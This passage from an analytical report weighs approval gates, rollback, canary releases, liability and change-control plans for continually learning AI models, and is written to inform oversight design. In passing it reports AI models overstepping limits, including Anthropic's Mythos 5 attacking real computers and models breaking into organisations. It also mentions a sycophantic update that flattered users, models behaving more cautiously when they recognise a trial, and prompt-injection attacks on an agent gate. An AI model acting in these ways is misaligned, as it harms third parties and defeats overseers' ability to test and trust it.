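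It also assumes that the operator never rolls back a good update by mistake. Such mistakes would do more harm when every update goes live, because more good updates could be rolled back.

Finally, the rule treats updates as independent. If a rollback also discards 19 later updates, as in the CodeBot example, the operator can add the value of those updates to I. But the rule can't handle two updates that do harm only in combination.

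### A worked example

Suppose π = 0.9, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. A good update gains 1 unit per day for 10 days. A bad update does 5 units of harm per day for 3 days, plus the lasting harm. Approval takes 1 day and costs nothing.

Out of 100 candidates, 90 are good. The gate refuses 18 of them, which loses 180 units, and delays the other 72 by a day, which loses 72 more. These losses total 252 units, and the gate stops eight of the ten bad updates. Approval first is therefore better if each bad update would have lost more than 252/8 = 31.5 units. The three days before reversal account for 15 of those units, so approval first is better when I exceeds 16.5.

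| Change to the example | Benefit lost per 100 candidates, including review costs | Bad updates stopped | Approval wins if I exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 252 | 8 | 16.5 |
| Gate misses more bad updates (β = 0.6) | 252 | 4 | 48 |
| Approval takes five days (d = 5) | 540 | 8 | 52.5 |
| Gate refuses fewer good updates (α = 0.9) | 171 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Reversal takes one day (T = 1) | 252 | 8 | 26.5 |
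| Review costs 1 unit per candidate (c = 1) | 352 | 8 | 29 |

If β rises to 0.6, the gate stops half as many bad updates for the same loss of benefit, so each bad update has to be twice as harmful to justify the gate. If approval takes five days instead of one, each of the 72 accepted updates loses five days of benefit.

In the original example, wrong refusals are a larger loss than the one-day wait. Halving them would therefore help the operator more than removing the wait entirely, which would only lower the threshold to 7.5. Faster rollback favours applying updates at once, but even if rollback were instant, approval first would be better once *I* exceeded 31.5, because a fast rollback does not reduce lasting harm.

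If the lasting harm is very large, not updating at all is better than either arrangement. Per 100 candidates, the good updates that pass the gate are worth 648 units in total, but two bad ones also pass. Once I exceeds 309, those two do more harm than the good ones are worth. With β at 0.6, the threshold falls to 93.

### Where averages mislead

The experiments described earlier don't give values of α and β for human reviewers judging real updates, so an operator has to estimate them from its own records. If one of its last 20 candidates was harmful, the true share of harmful candidates could plausibly be from well under 1% to about 25%. At 25%, approval first is better in the example even if bad updates leave no lasting harm, but at 1% it is better only if I exceeds 331.5.

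Using averages can also give the wrong result when π and β change together. Suppose half of the candidates come from familiar work, where π is 0.98 and β is 0.1, and half from unfamiliar work, where π is 0.82 and β is 0.7. The gate stops 3.6 bad updates per 100 candidates, not the six calculated from the averages of 0.9 and 0.4, because most bad updates come from unfamiliar work, where the gate misses more of them. The threshold for I is 55, not the 27 that the averages give.

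Rare disasters cause a different problem. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 bad updates leave lasting harm of 2 units and the other one leaves 50,000. The average is about 52, so approval first is clearly better. But an operator that has seen 100 bad updates has a 90% chance of never having seen the extreme one, and in that case it would conclude from its records that it should apply updates at once. The gate's ability to catch that one kind of update matters most here, and β doesn't measure it. One loss of 50,000 could also bankrupt a company that would survive 1,000 losses of 50.

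Averages also don't show who benefits and who is harmed. Suppose I is 10, and all the harm from CodeBot's bad updates falls on customers whose payment data thieves steal. Compared with approval first, applying updates at once gains the company 2.52 units per candidate and does 2 more units of harm to the customers. Applying updates at once still comes out ahead by 0.52 units in total, but the customers get none of the gain, and the rule doesn't require the company to compensate them.

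### The extra value of waiting

When a choice can't be undone and better information is coming, waiting has a value that a simple average leaves out. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made this argument about developing wild land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who wait can still build the road if they later learn that people value the forest little, but once they build it, they can't get the forest back if they learn that people value it highly.

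Suppose an update has a 90% chance of gaining 10 units over ten days and a 10% chance of causing a permanent loss of 60. Applying it at once gains 9 − 6 = 3 units on average. If a one-day test shows for certain whether the update is good, the operator can discard a bad one and still get nine days of benefit from a good one. Waiting for the test then gains 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 units on average.

If the operator waited a day and learned nothing, it would get only 8.1 − 6 = 2.1. Economists call the difference of 6 the quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment. If a rollback after one day could limit the loss to 5, applying the update at once would be worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, more than the 8.1 from waiting and learning.

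According to an OECD chapter on this idea, uncertainty and irreversibility don't justify waiting unless there is also an opportunity to learn. Leaving a candidate in a queue for two days before anyone looks at it doesn't make it safer. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the corresponding rule for investors, who should commit only when the cost of waiting is greater than the expected value of the information they would gain.

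The expected-loss rule accounts for what an operator learns from one review, but it assumes every refusal is final. An operator that keeps refused candidates and retests them once it has better tests can recover some of the lost benefit, so the rule somewhat undervalues requiring approval first.

### When the delay itself can't be undone

Waiting can also cause permanent losses. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, points out that delay often reduces the total benefit and sometimes misses an important opportunity. It also treats reversibility as a matter of degree, since some effects fade by themselves and people can partly reverse others.

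Suppose CodeBot's candidates are security fixes, and each day without the fix carries a 1% chance of a break-in that does 500 units of permanent damage. A fix is then worth 5 units per day instead of 1. With the other numbers unchanged, approval first is better only if I exceeds 142.5. An operator that gives security fixes the same review as other updates may therefore cause more harm through the delay than the review prevents.

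Another objection is that some harms appear only in real use. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a regulator who decides how widely to allow an AI technology in each of two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out after the first period equals the share of full adoption that the regulator allowed.

Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, a harmful technology also does damage of 4, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If nobody could learn anything, the regulator should allow the technology only if its chance of being harmful, μ, is below 25%. But if full adoption reveals the harm and the regulator can then withdraw the technology, allowing it is worth

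1 − 4μ + 0.9(1 − μ)

This is positive whenever μ is below about 39%. (Gans's manuscript gives a higher limit because of a sign error.) The regulator can accept an expected loss in the first period because it learns something it can use in the second. If adoption were permanent, full adoption would be best only when μ is below about 15%.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) conclude in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that society should adopt such technologies gradually. Gans traces the disagreement to their model's assumption that society learns about the risks as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Under that assumption, the regulator doesn't need to release the technology to learn about its risks.

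Whether a model update should wait for approval depends on the kind of fault it might have. A reviewer who reads CodeBot's certificate lesson can see the danger before anyone uses it, so waiting for her makes sense. A two-day review would probably miss a harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses, and real use would reveal it sooner.

The more a small trial can reveal, the weaker the case for releasing a model to everyone immediately. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes that a small trial can reveal proportionally more than a large one. For example, a trial with a quarter of the users needed for certainty might have a 50% chance of producing useful information. In Gans's model, adoption at a quarter of the full level has only a 25% chance of revealing the harm.

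### Whether the prospect of paying is enough

An operator that had to pay for all the harm its updates caused would have reason to follow the expected-loss rule even if no one forced it to require approval. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares this kind of liability with safety rules that apply before any harm occurs. Which works better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible can pay for the harm, whether anyone is likely to sue them, and how much each approach costs to administer.

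In Shavell's formal model, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), someone who does harm H pays only if the victim sues, and can't pay more than they own. If q is the chance of a lawsuit and y is the value of their assets, they expect to pay

q × min(H, y)

In the worked example, approval first is better for society whenever a bad update does more than 31.5 units of harm. Suppose an update does 50 units of harm, but only half of such cases lead to a lawsuit. The operator then expects to pay 25, which is below the threshold, so it finds skipping approval cheaper.

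Limited assets can also lead an operator to skip approval. In the example with rare disasters, bad updates did about 67 units of harm on average, including the harm before reversal. If the operator owned only 5,000 units, it would treat the loss of 50,000 as a loss of 5,000, the most it could pay. Its expected payment would then be about 22 units even if every victim sued, so it would skip approval.

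Shavell notes that lawsuits are unlikely when harm is hard to trace, appears late, or affects many people slightly. Learning systems can cause harm in all of these ways. A user who got flattering advice from GPT-4o for four days had little reason to sue, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed. A victim might need to show which version gave a particular answer and which update caused the fault, but would depend on the operator for those records, and the operator might not have kept them.

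Liability also fails if the operator underestimates the risk. If 10% of candidates are bad but the operator believes only 5% are, it will think approval is worthwhile only when a bad update causes a loss of more than 66.5 units. Guerreiro and colleagues show that charging developers for the harm they cause leads to good decisions if developers and society agree about the risks, but not if developers are more optimistic.

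Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a trial with a limited group, then decide after any trial whether to allow wider release. They prefer this to charging developers in advance based on the regulator's own estimate of the harm, because in the model the correct charge depends on what each developer privately believes, and developers would gain by pretending to be more worried than they are.

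That result depends on the model's assumptions. An earlier version of the paper by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough alone, and favoured combining mandatory tests with liability when tests are cheap. Insurance could in principle help operators pay for large losses and give insurers a reason to demand careful checks. But the 2026 version notes that major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

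### What fixed rules cost

Liability still has two advantages over requiring approval for every update. The operator usually knows more about its updates than a regulator does, and courts have to act only after harm occurs, whereas approval requires reviewing every candidate update, harmful or not. In the worked example, requiring approval loses 1.32 units per candidate when updates cause no lasting harm and gains 6.68 when they cause lasting harm of 100.

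Shavell illustrates the choice with people whose accidents would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. A regulator who can't tell them apart does best by requiring each to spend $86.12 on precautions, which makes low-risk people spend too much and lets high-risk people spend too little.

| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better if used alone | Best required spending if used together |
|---|---|---|---|
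| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

Combining required spending with liability works best in the first two cases. The required spending can be lower because the prospect of lawsuits leads the riskier people to spend more than the minimum. In the third case, that prospect is too weak to make anyone spend more, so liability adds nothing. For learning systems, this supports a modest minimum check for all updates, with operators still liable for harm from updates that pass it.

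It is less clear who should pay when one company builds a model and another lets it learn. An opinion piece in Mint, an Indian newspaper, proposes strict liability for companies that use continually learning models, so they would pay for harm however careful they had been. The developer would first have to build safeguards that survive further learning. Its liability would then end "at the meter", as an electricity supplier's does when a customer's home wiring is faulty.

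The proposal suits a law firm that trains a model on its own files, because the firm chooses what the model learns. But a small firm may not be able to pay for a serious accident, and may understand the model's weights less well than the developer does. The comparison with electricity is also limited, because a customer's data can change the model itself and weaken the developer's safeguards, whereas faulty wiring in a house doesn't change the power station. If harm followed, a court would have to decide whether the safeguards were too weak or the customer's training was careless.

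The division of liability between trainer and deployer doesn't apply to a company such as Cursor, which both trained and deployed Composer and so would be liable in both roles.

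## Designs that combine approval and rollback

An operator can let a few people use an update before anyone approves it for the rest, or ask for human approval only where a mistake would be serious.

### Releasing an update in stages

A staged release of a new CodeBot version could go like this:

1. The operator runs automatic tests and drops the candidate if it fails.
2. In a silent trial, the operator copies live requests to the candidate and records its answers. Users see only the incumbent's answers.
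3. In a canary release, the candidate serves 1% of users while the incumbent serves the rest.
4. A reviewer looks at the results and decides whether to release the candidate more widely.

The silent trial shows how the candidate handles real requests, including kinds that the test writers didn't anticipate. The operator has to block the candidate's actions, or an agent that sends emails would send every email twice. The trial can't show how people react to the candidate. In a longer conversation, the user's second message responds to the incumbent's first answer, so the copied conversation soon stops resembling one that the candidate would have had.

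The canary fills this gap. To make the comparison fair, the operator picks the canary users at random and compares them with a random group that uses the incumbent during the same hours.

The reviewer then has evidence from real use and spends no time on candidates that failed earlier. But the stages help only if they measure the right things. OpenAI's sycophantic update, for example, passed automatic tests and a trial with a small group of users, who liked it.

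### What a 1% canary gains and loses

On a service with a million uses a day, a 1% canary handles 10,000. Until someone notices a fault, it causes harm at one hundredth the rate it would in a full release. If the warning comes after a fixed time, for example from a security scan three days later, the total harm is also one hundredth as large.

The gain is smaller when the operator has to detect the fault from complaints, because the evidence also builds up a hundred times more slowly. In the earlier example, a rise in the complaint rate from 1% to 1.5% took about 12,600 uses to detect, and deciding and reverting took three hours.

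| | Released to everyone | 1% canary |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the alarm | 18 minutes | 30 hours |
| Extra complaints before the alarm | 63 | 63 |
| Extra complaints while deciding and reverting | 625 | 6 |
| Total extra complaints | 688 | 69 |

The canary prevents about 90% of the extra complaints, nearly all of them after the alarm.

The canary is much weaker against rare harms. To be fairly sure of seeing a harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses, an operator needs about 300,000 uses, which take seven hours in a full release and 30 days in the canary. Most operators couldn't wait that long, so they would widen the release step by step. The table assumes one day at each step.

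| Share of users | Total uses so far | Chance of having seen the harm | Expected cases so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 110,000 | 67% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 610,000 | 99.8% | 6.1 |

A full release would cause ten cases of the rare harm on the first day. A first day without any cases at a 1% release is therefore almost no evidence that the harm is absent. If even one case is unacceptable, the operator needs some other protection.

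Canaries also work poorly with training on live use. Cursor's method needs data from the newest version, and a canary serving 1% of users would take 200 hours to collect the data that all users generate in two. If an operator produces a new version every five hours and runs each canary for 30 hours, six versions will be on trial at once. To train this way, it has to use a larger canary or accept slower learning.

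### Choosing which updates need sign-off

Zhou and colleagues order updates by how deeply they change the system, from stored material to control code to weights. Deeper updates can influence more decisions and are harder to trace or reverse. An operator can decide how much reviewer time to give each update based on how many decisions it could influence and how hard it would be to reverse.

Whether a review is worth doing depends partly on how many people use the update, because the review takes the same time however many there are. In the worked example for the expected-loss rule, with lasting harm set at 20 units per bad update, approval prevents 280 units of harm per 100 candidates and loses 252 units of benefit, a net gain of 0.28 units per candidate. If the time spent on a review is valued at 1 unit, the review isn't worth doing. If the update reaches four times as many people, the gain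 rises to 1.12 units and the review is worth doing.

Reversibility matters because rollback doesn't remove lasting harm. For CodeBot, the operator might set these levels:

| Update | Who it affects | What rollback would leave behind | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A note on one developer's preferred layout | One person | Almost nothing | Apply at once and show the developer |
| A rule about one project's build commands | One team | Some wasted work | Apply at once, with time for a veto |
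| New weights | Every user | Code that developers have already accepted | Staged release, with sign-off before wide use |
| Permission to change the live payment server | The company's customers | Possible theft of payment data | Sign-off before any use |

This could make the workload manageable. In the earlier example, reviewing a candidate every five hours took 19.2 hours a day. If only a quarter of the candidates need a full review, the total falls to 4.8 hours, which one person can fit into a shift.

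The weak point is deciding which level an update belongs to. CodeBot applied its certificate lesson to the payment server, even though the lesson looks like a minor rule about one test server. The operator should therefore judge a lesson's reach by where the system can use it, not where the system learned it. The operator also shouldn't let the system choose the level for its own updates.

### Automatic tightening, human loosening

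An operator can also let a system make its own rules stricter but require a person's approval to relax them. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a system of this kind called Antaḥkaraṇa, which controls what AI agents may do. A control program outside the model scores the risk of each proposed action. Depending on the score and the type of action, it allows the action, notifies someone or blocks it. Each action needs a single-use permit from this program before it can go ahead.

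The system can propose changes only to its risk thresholds and its list of blocked actions. A fixed procedure determines whether each proposal makes the rules stricter or looser, so the system can't get a looser rule adopted by mislabeling it. Stricter rules may take effect automatically after passing the tests, but looser ones always need a person's approval. Each proposal includes a prediction of its effect on recorded cases, and the system drops the proposal if the prediction is wrong. In a demonstration, the system changed the risk score at which it notifies someone, lowering it from 0.80 to 0.59.

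The reasoning is that a mistaken restriction usually stops some useful work, while a mistaken permission can allow lasting damage. But restrictions can also do harm, for instance by blocking an urgent security fix, and the harm accumulates. If 20 new restrictions each blocked 2% of the legitimate actions that the earlier ones let through, together they would block about a third of all legitimate actions. Antaḥkaraṇa's tests check for false alarms, but this prevents such harm only if the recorded cases resemble the work that the new rule would block.

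In one test, the system blocked all 432 attacks that tried to slip instructions to the agent. Even if those attacks were a random sample of the ones it will face, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.7%. The paper also proves that no action can bypass the control program, but the proof covers a simplified model with 291 possible states and leaves out the learned component that scores risk. All the results come from the project's own tests, as the paper acknowledges.

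The method needs rules that a program can rank from strict to loose. Thresholds are easy to rank, but new weights aren't, because a single update might make a model stricter about malware and looser about private data.

### Immediate use with a veto period

*Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (Costa, 2025) describes a technical support assistant at Adobe. After each session, a language model reads the transcript and proposes changes to the assistant's instructions, its notes on users' preferences or its tools. The changes take effect immediately, before anyone approves them.

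The system then compares users' one-to-five-star ratings from before and after the change. It keeps the change if the average rises by at least 0.05 stars and the rise is statistically significant. If the change fails, the system repairs it and tries once more. If it fails again, the system rolls it back. Administrators can see every change on a dashboard and reverse it with one click during a set review period. The system takes their vetoes into account so that it doesn't keep proposing the same changes.

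The ratings test would need a lot of data to work well. Suppose individual ratings typically differ from the average by about one star. With 50 sessions before the change and 50 after, the average would have to rise by about a third of a star to pass. Detecting a true gain of 0.05 stars four times out of five would take about 4,900 sessions on each side, so a small support team would reverse most useful changes. A useless change has two chances to pass, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, so up to about 10% of useless changes would stay. Ratings also miss harmful behavior that users like, such as flattery.

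The veto is a separate protection, and its weakness is that an update counts as approved unless a reviewer objects. If she falls behind, updates stay in service unread, whereas under a sign-off rule they would wait. If she reads half of the changes in time and catches 80% of the bad ones she reads, 60% of all bad changes stay in service. A veto period therefore suits updates that do little lasting harm.

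In Costa's design, further training eventually incorporates the accumulated changes into the model's weights. After that, one click can no longer remove a single change, so the review period should end before the training starts.

Costa reports 2.4 to 5 times as much work done and about 80% fewer false statements in audited answers. The data come from Costa's own support work and cover the whole system, so they are weak evidence for the veto in particular.

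### Limits on a version under trial

A canary reduces the number of people exposed to a bad version, but one agent can still do something irreversible on its first day. The operator can prevent this by restricting what the version may do until the trial ends. Costa recommends that a tool ask the user to confirm before it changes anything outside the assistant. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, lists similar safeguards, including minimal access rights, isolated environments for running tools, and ways for a person to approve an action or take over.

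During its trial, CodeBot could be allowed to suggest code for any server but not to install code on the payment server. The operator could set a spending limit for an agent that buys things. If 100 agents are on trial and each can spend at most $50, losses from their purchases can't exceed $5,000, whatever the fault and however long it takes to find.

These limits have to be built into the systems around the model. Anthropic wrongly told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, and the model attacked real computers. Antaḥkaraṇa's permits are a better approach because they don't depend on the model's information about its situation.

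A restricted trial can't show what the version will do once it has full permissions. An assistant that drafted sensible emails for a week may still send one to the wrong person once it can send them. The operator should therefore extend permissions gradually as well, and keep monitoring the version after each step. As with safety tests, the model might also learn to recognise the trial and behave more cautiously during it.

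### Approving a kind of change in advance

A regulator can approve a plan for a type of update once instead of examining each update. If reviewing the plan takes 200 hours and the plan covers 100 updates, the review averages two hours per update, and no update has to wait for the regulator. But the regulator never sees the updates themselves, so it relies on the tests that the plan requires to catch bad ones.

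In the US, the maker of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. The FDA recommends that the plan describe the planned changes, give the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and assess their effects.

The plan for an imaginary program that looks for lung disease on scans might say that the maker will retrain it every three months on new scans from the same types of scanner. It might require the new version to match the old one on a protected set of test scans, with separate results for each scanner. The assessment would cover risks such as better results on one scanner hiding worse results on another. Teaching the program to look for heart disease would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

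A real example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a change control plan for later modifications.

The FDA published its guidance on AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. Other countries are adopting the idea, and Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that an international forum of device regulators has issued final guidance for medical software in general. That guidance assumes the device keeps its original purpose. The FDA takes a similar position, with a few exceptions, such as allowing a device to work with additional equipment.

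It is still unclear how this will apply to devices built on language models. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and invited comments until 19 October. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the discussion paper raises the possibility of continuous adjustment after release, but is neither policy nor draft guidance.

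The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined the change at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

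For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, providers carry out the assessment themselves, so no outside body approves the planned changes the way the FDA does for medical devices.

The exemption will matter only when the duties for high-risk systems apply. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, explains that the EU postponed these duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The new dates, given in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as toys. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, reports that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial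 modification in June 2026.

### Checking that an update stayed within its declared scope

Advance approval works only if an update changes what its developer said it would change and nothing else. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) proposes a way to test this.

Before training, the developer declares which requests the update may affect. The researchers call this set the declared change envelope. The developer also publishes a hash of the declaration, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text, so nobody can redraw the envelope afterwards to fit the results. After training, the operator runs the old and new versions on the same real requests and counts how often their decisions differ outside the envelope:

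leakage = P(decision changes | request is outside the envelope)

The operator doesn't need to know the correct answers, because it only compares the two versions.

An operator needs at least 149 requests to certify, with 95% confidence, that leakage is no more than 2%. If the true leakage were 2%, the chance of seeing no changed decision in 149 requests would be 0.98¹⁴⁹, or about 4.9%. Usama and Qadir's test needs 172 requests if no decision changes, but it lets the operator look at the results at any time and stop when there is enough evidence. In their simulations, an operator that instead recalculated an ordinary confidence bound after every five requests wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was right at the limit.

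The researchers trained several models on narrow tasks and tested them on multiple-choice questions from eleven fields. One update trained the models on medicine, another on law, and a third on a company rule for sorting news that puts science and technology articles under "Business". The table shows leakage for two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, when the update was an adapter.

| Update | Qwen, ordinary training | Qwen, anchored | Llama, ordinary training | Llama, anchored |
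|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9.9% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Law | 9.5% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| News rule | 21.8% | 1.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

Running the same model twice with its requests grouped differently changed less than 1% of decisions, so nearly all of this leakage came from the updates.

Much of the change did not show up in average scores. Qwen's medical update raised accuracy on other subjects by 1.1 percentage points, but 7.7% of the decisions on those subjects had switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

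The news rule went wrong in much the same way as CodeBot's certificate lesson. In the training examples, "Business" was always option C, so the models partly learned to prefer the letter C. More than 80% of their changed decisions outside the envelope were switches to C. Shuffling the options during training cut leakage to 7.9% for Qwen and 11.4% for Llama.

In anchoring, the developer takes unlabelled questions in the same format as the real requests and penalises the new version during training when its answer probabilities on them move away from the old version's. None of the ordinary adapter updates could be certified, even at a limit of 5%. With a suitable penalty for each, all six anchored updates in the table passed after 200 to 1,750 requests. All six passed again when the researchers retrained them with new random seeds and tested them on questions held back until the end.

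In one case, anchoring reduced the gain from training. On the full set of medical questions, Qwen gained 2.8 points from ordinary training but only 1.5 to 2.2 from anchored training. Anchoring also didn't work for every model, since no version of Mistral-7B passed reliably.

In every matched comparison, reinforcement learning changed fewer decisions outside the envelope than ordinary adapter training did, but it still changed 5% to 27% of them. Anchoring reduced this to between 1.2% and 4.3%. The experiments didn't include training on feedback from long conversations with real users, which is closer to what Cursor does.

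The method's largest limitation is that it works only for outputs that resemble a choice between options. In open-ended chat, regrouping the requests alone changed the substance of 21% of Qwen's answers and 11% of Llama's, so no update could pass. CodeBot's operator could avoid this problem for one question by having a program record whether each piece of code checks the server's certificate. If the envelope covered only the test server, every missing check in payment code would count as leakage.

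An average can also hide a concentrated change. One update that taught the models false facts leaked 5% to 7% overall after anchoring, yet it changed about 90% of the answers to one related group of questions. Usama and Qadir recommend declaring and certifying important groups separately. A certificate doesn't show whether a change was good, so the operator still has to test the quality of changes inside the envelope.

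### Whether two checks are safer than one

Most of these designs use an approval check before release and monitoring afterward. Suppose the check misses 20% of bad updates and monitoring misses 25%. If their mistakes are independent, 5% of bad updates (0.20 × 0.25) get past both. But Cheng and colleagues point out that adding a test does nothing if it makes exactly the same mistakes as the existing tests. In this example, if monitoring misses everything that the approval check misses, 20% of bad updates get past both.

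Between these cases, the share depends on the correlation r between the two checks' misses:

P(both miss) = βm + r√[β(1 − β)m(1 − m)]

Here β is the gate's miss rate and m is the miss rate of monitoring.

| Correlation (r) | Bad updates that both checks miss | Share of the gate's misses that monitoring also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 51% |
| 0.87, the highest possible here | 20% | 100% |

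Even a modest correlation doubles the number of bad updates that escape.

Both checks can miss the same bad updates even when neither influences the other, because some faults are hard for both to find. For example, 80% of bad updates might have obvious faults and 20% subtle ones.

| Kind of fault | Share of bad updates | Gate misses | Monitoring misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 80% | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
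| Subtle | 20% | 80% | 85% | 68% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 25% | 14% |

The two checks err independently within each kind of bad update, but 14% of all bad updates get past both. That is nearly three times the 5% an operator would expect from multiplying the checks' average miss rates.

OpenAI's sycophantic update is a likely example of overlap, because the A/B test before release and any monitor that counted complaints afterwards would both have relied on users' approval. Sign-off has the same problem if the reviewer reads only a summary of the automatic tests, because she will miss whatever those tests missed.

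An operator can reduce the overlap between what the gate and monitoring miss by using different kinds of evidence for each. For CodeBot, the gate could run security tests on the candidate's code, and monitoring could track how often the live version omits a certificate check. If each tends to catch what the other misses, fewer than 5% of bad updates might get past both.

The operator can measure the overlap by deliberately building faulty updates, as Qin and colleagues did with their robot, and running them through both checks in a test environment. If the checks' mistakes are independent, about five out of 100 such updates should get past both. If 15 do, the second check adds much less than it seems to. The result is probably optimistic, because engineers can plant only faults they have thought of.

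### Why small approved changes need a fixed reference

Limiting each update doesn't limit the combined effect of many updates. This problem, called bio-creep, also affects certificates for declared envelopes. Usama and Qadir prove that the total change outside all the declared envelopes is at most the sum of the leakage from each update. If each update may leak up to 5% and updates come every five hours, this bound reaches 100% after 20 updates, or just over four days, and no longer limits the total change.

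Comparing the latest version directly with the original gives a much better answer. The researchers applied four updates in a row to each model and measured how many decisions had changed outside all the envelopes.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Actual change, four ordinary updates | 19.0% | 41.1% |
| Actual change, four anchored updates | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Certified limit for the anchored updates, adding up the steps | 12.0% | 17.6% |
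| Certified limit for the anchored updates, direct comparison | 5.2% | 6.8% |

The direct limit is lower because the sum is the worst case, in which every update changes different decisions and none reverses an earlier change.

The envelopes also add up. If each update's envelope covers a different 9% of requests, 11 envelopes cover 99% of them, and a certificate about the remaining 1% is nearly useless. The operator therefore also has to compare quality with the reference version inside the envelopes, where updates were allowed to make changes.

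The per-update limit determines how often to make the comparison. If the operator will accept a total change of 10% outside the envelopes and certifies each update at 2%, it should compare the current version with the reference at least every five updates. With a release every five hours, that is about once a day. A program can make the comparison, but a person should examine the reference version and approve any replacement, because the comparison won't reveal a fault that the reference already contains.
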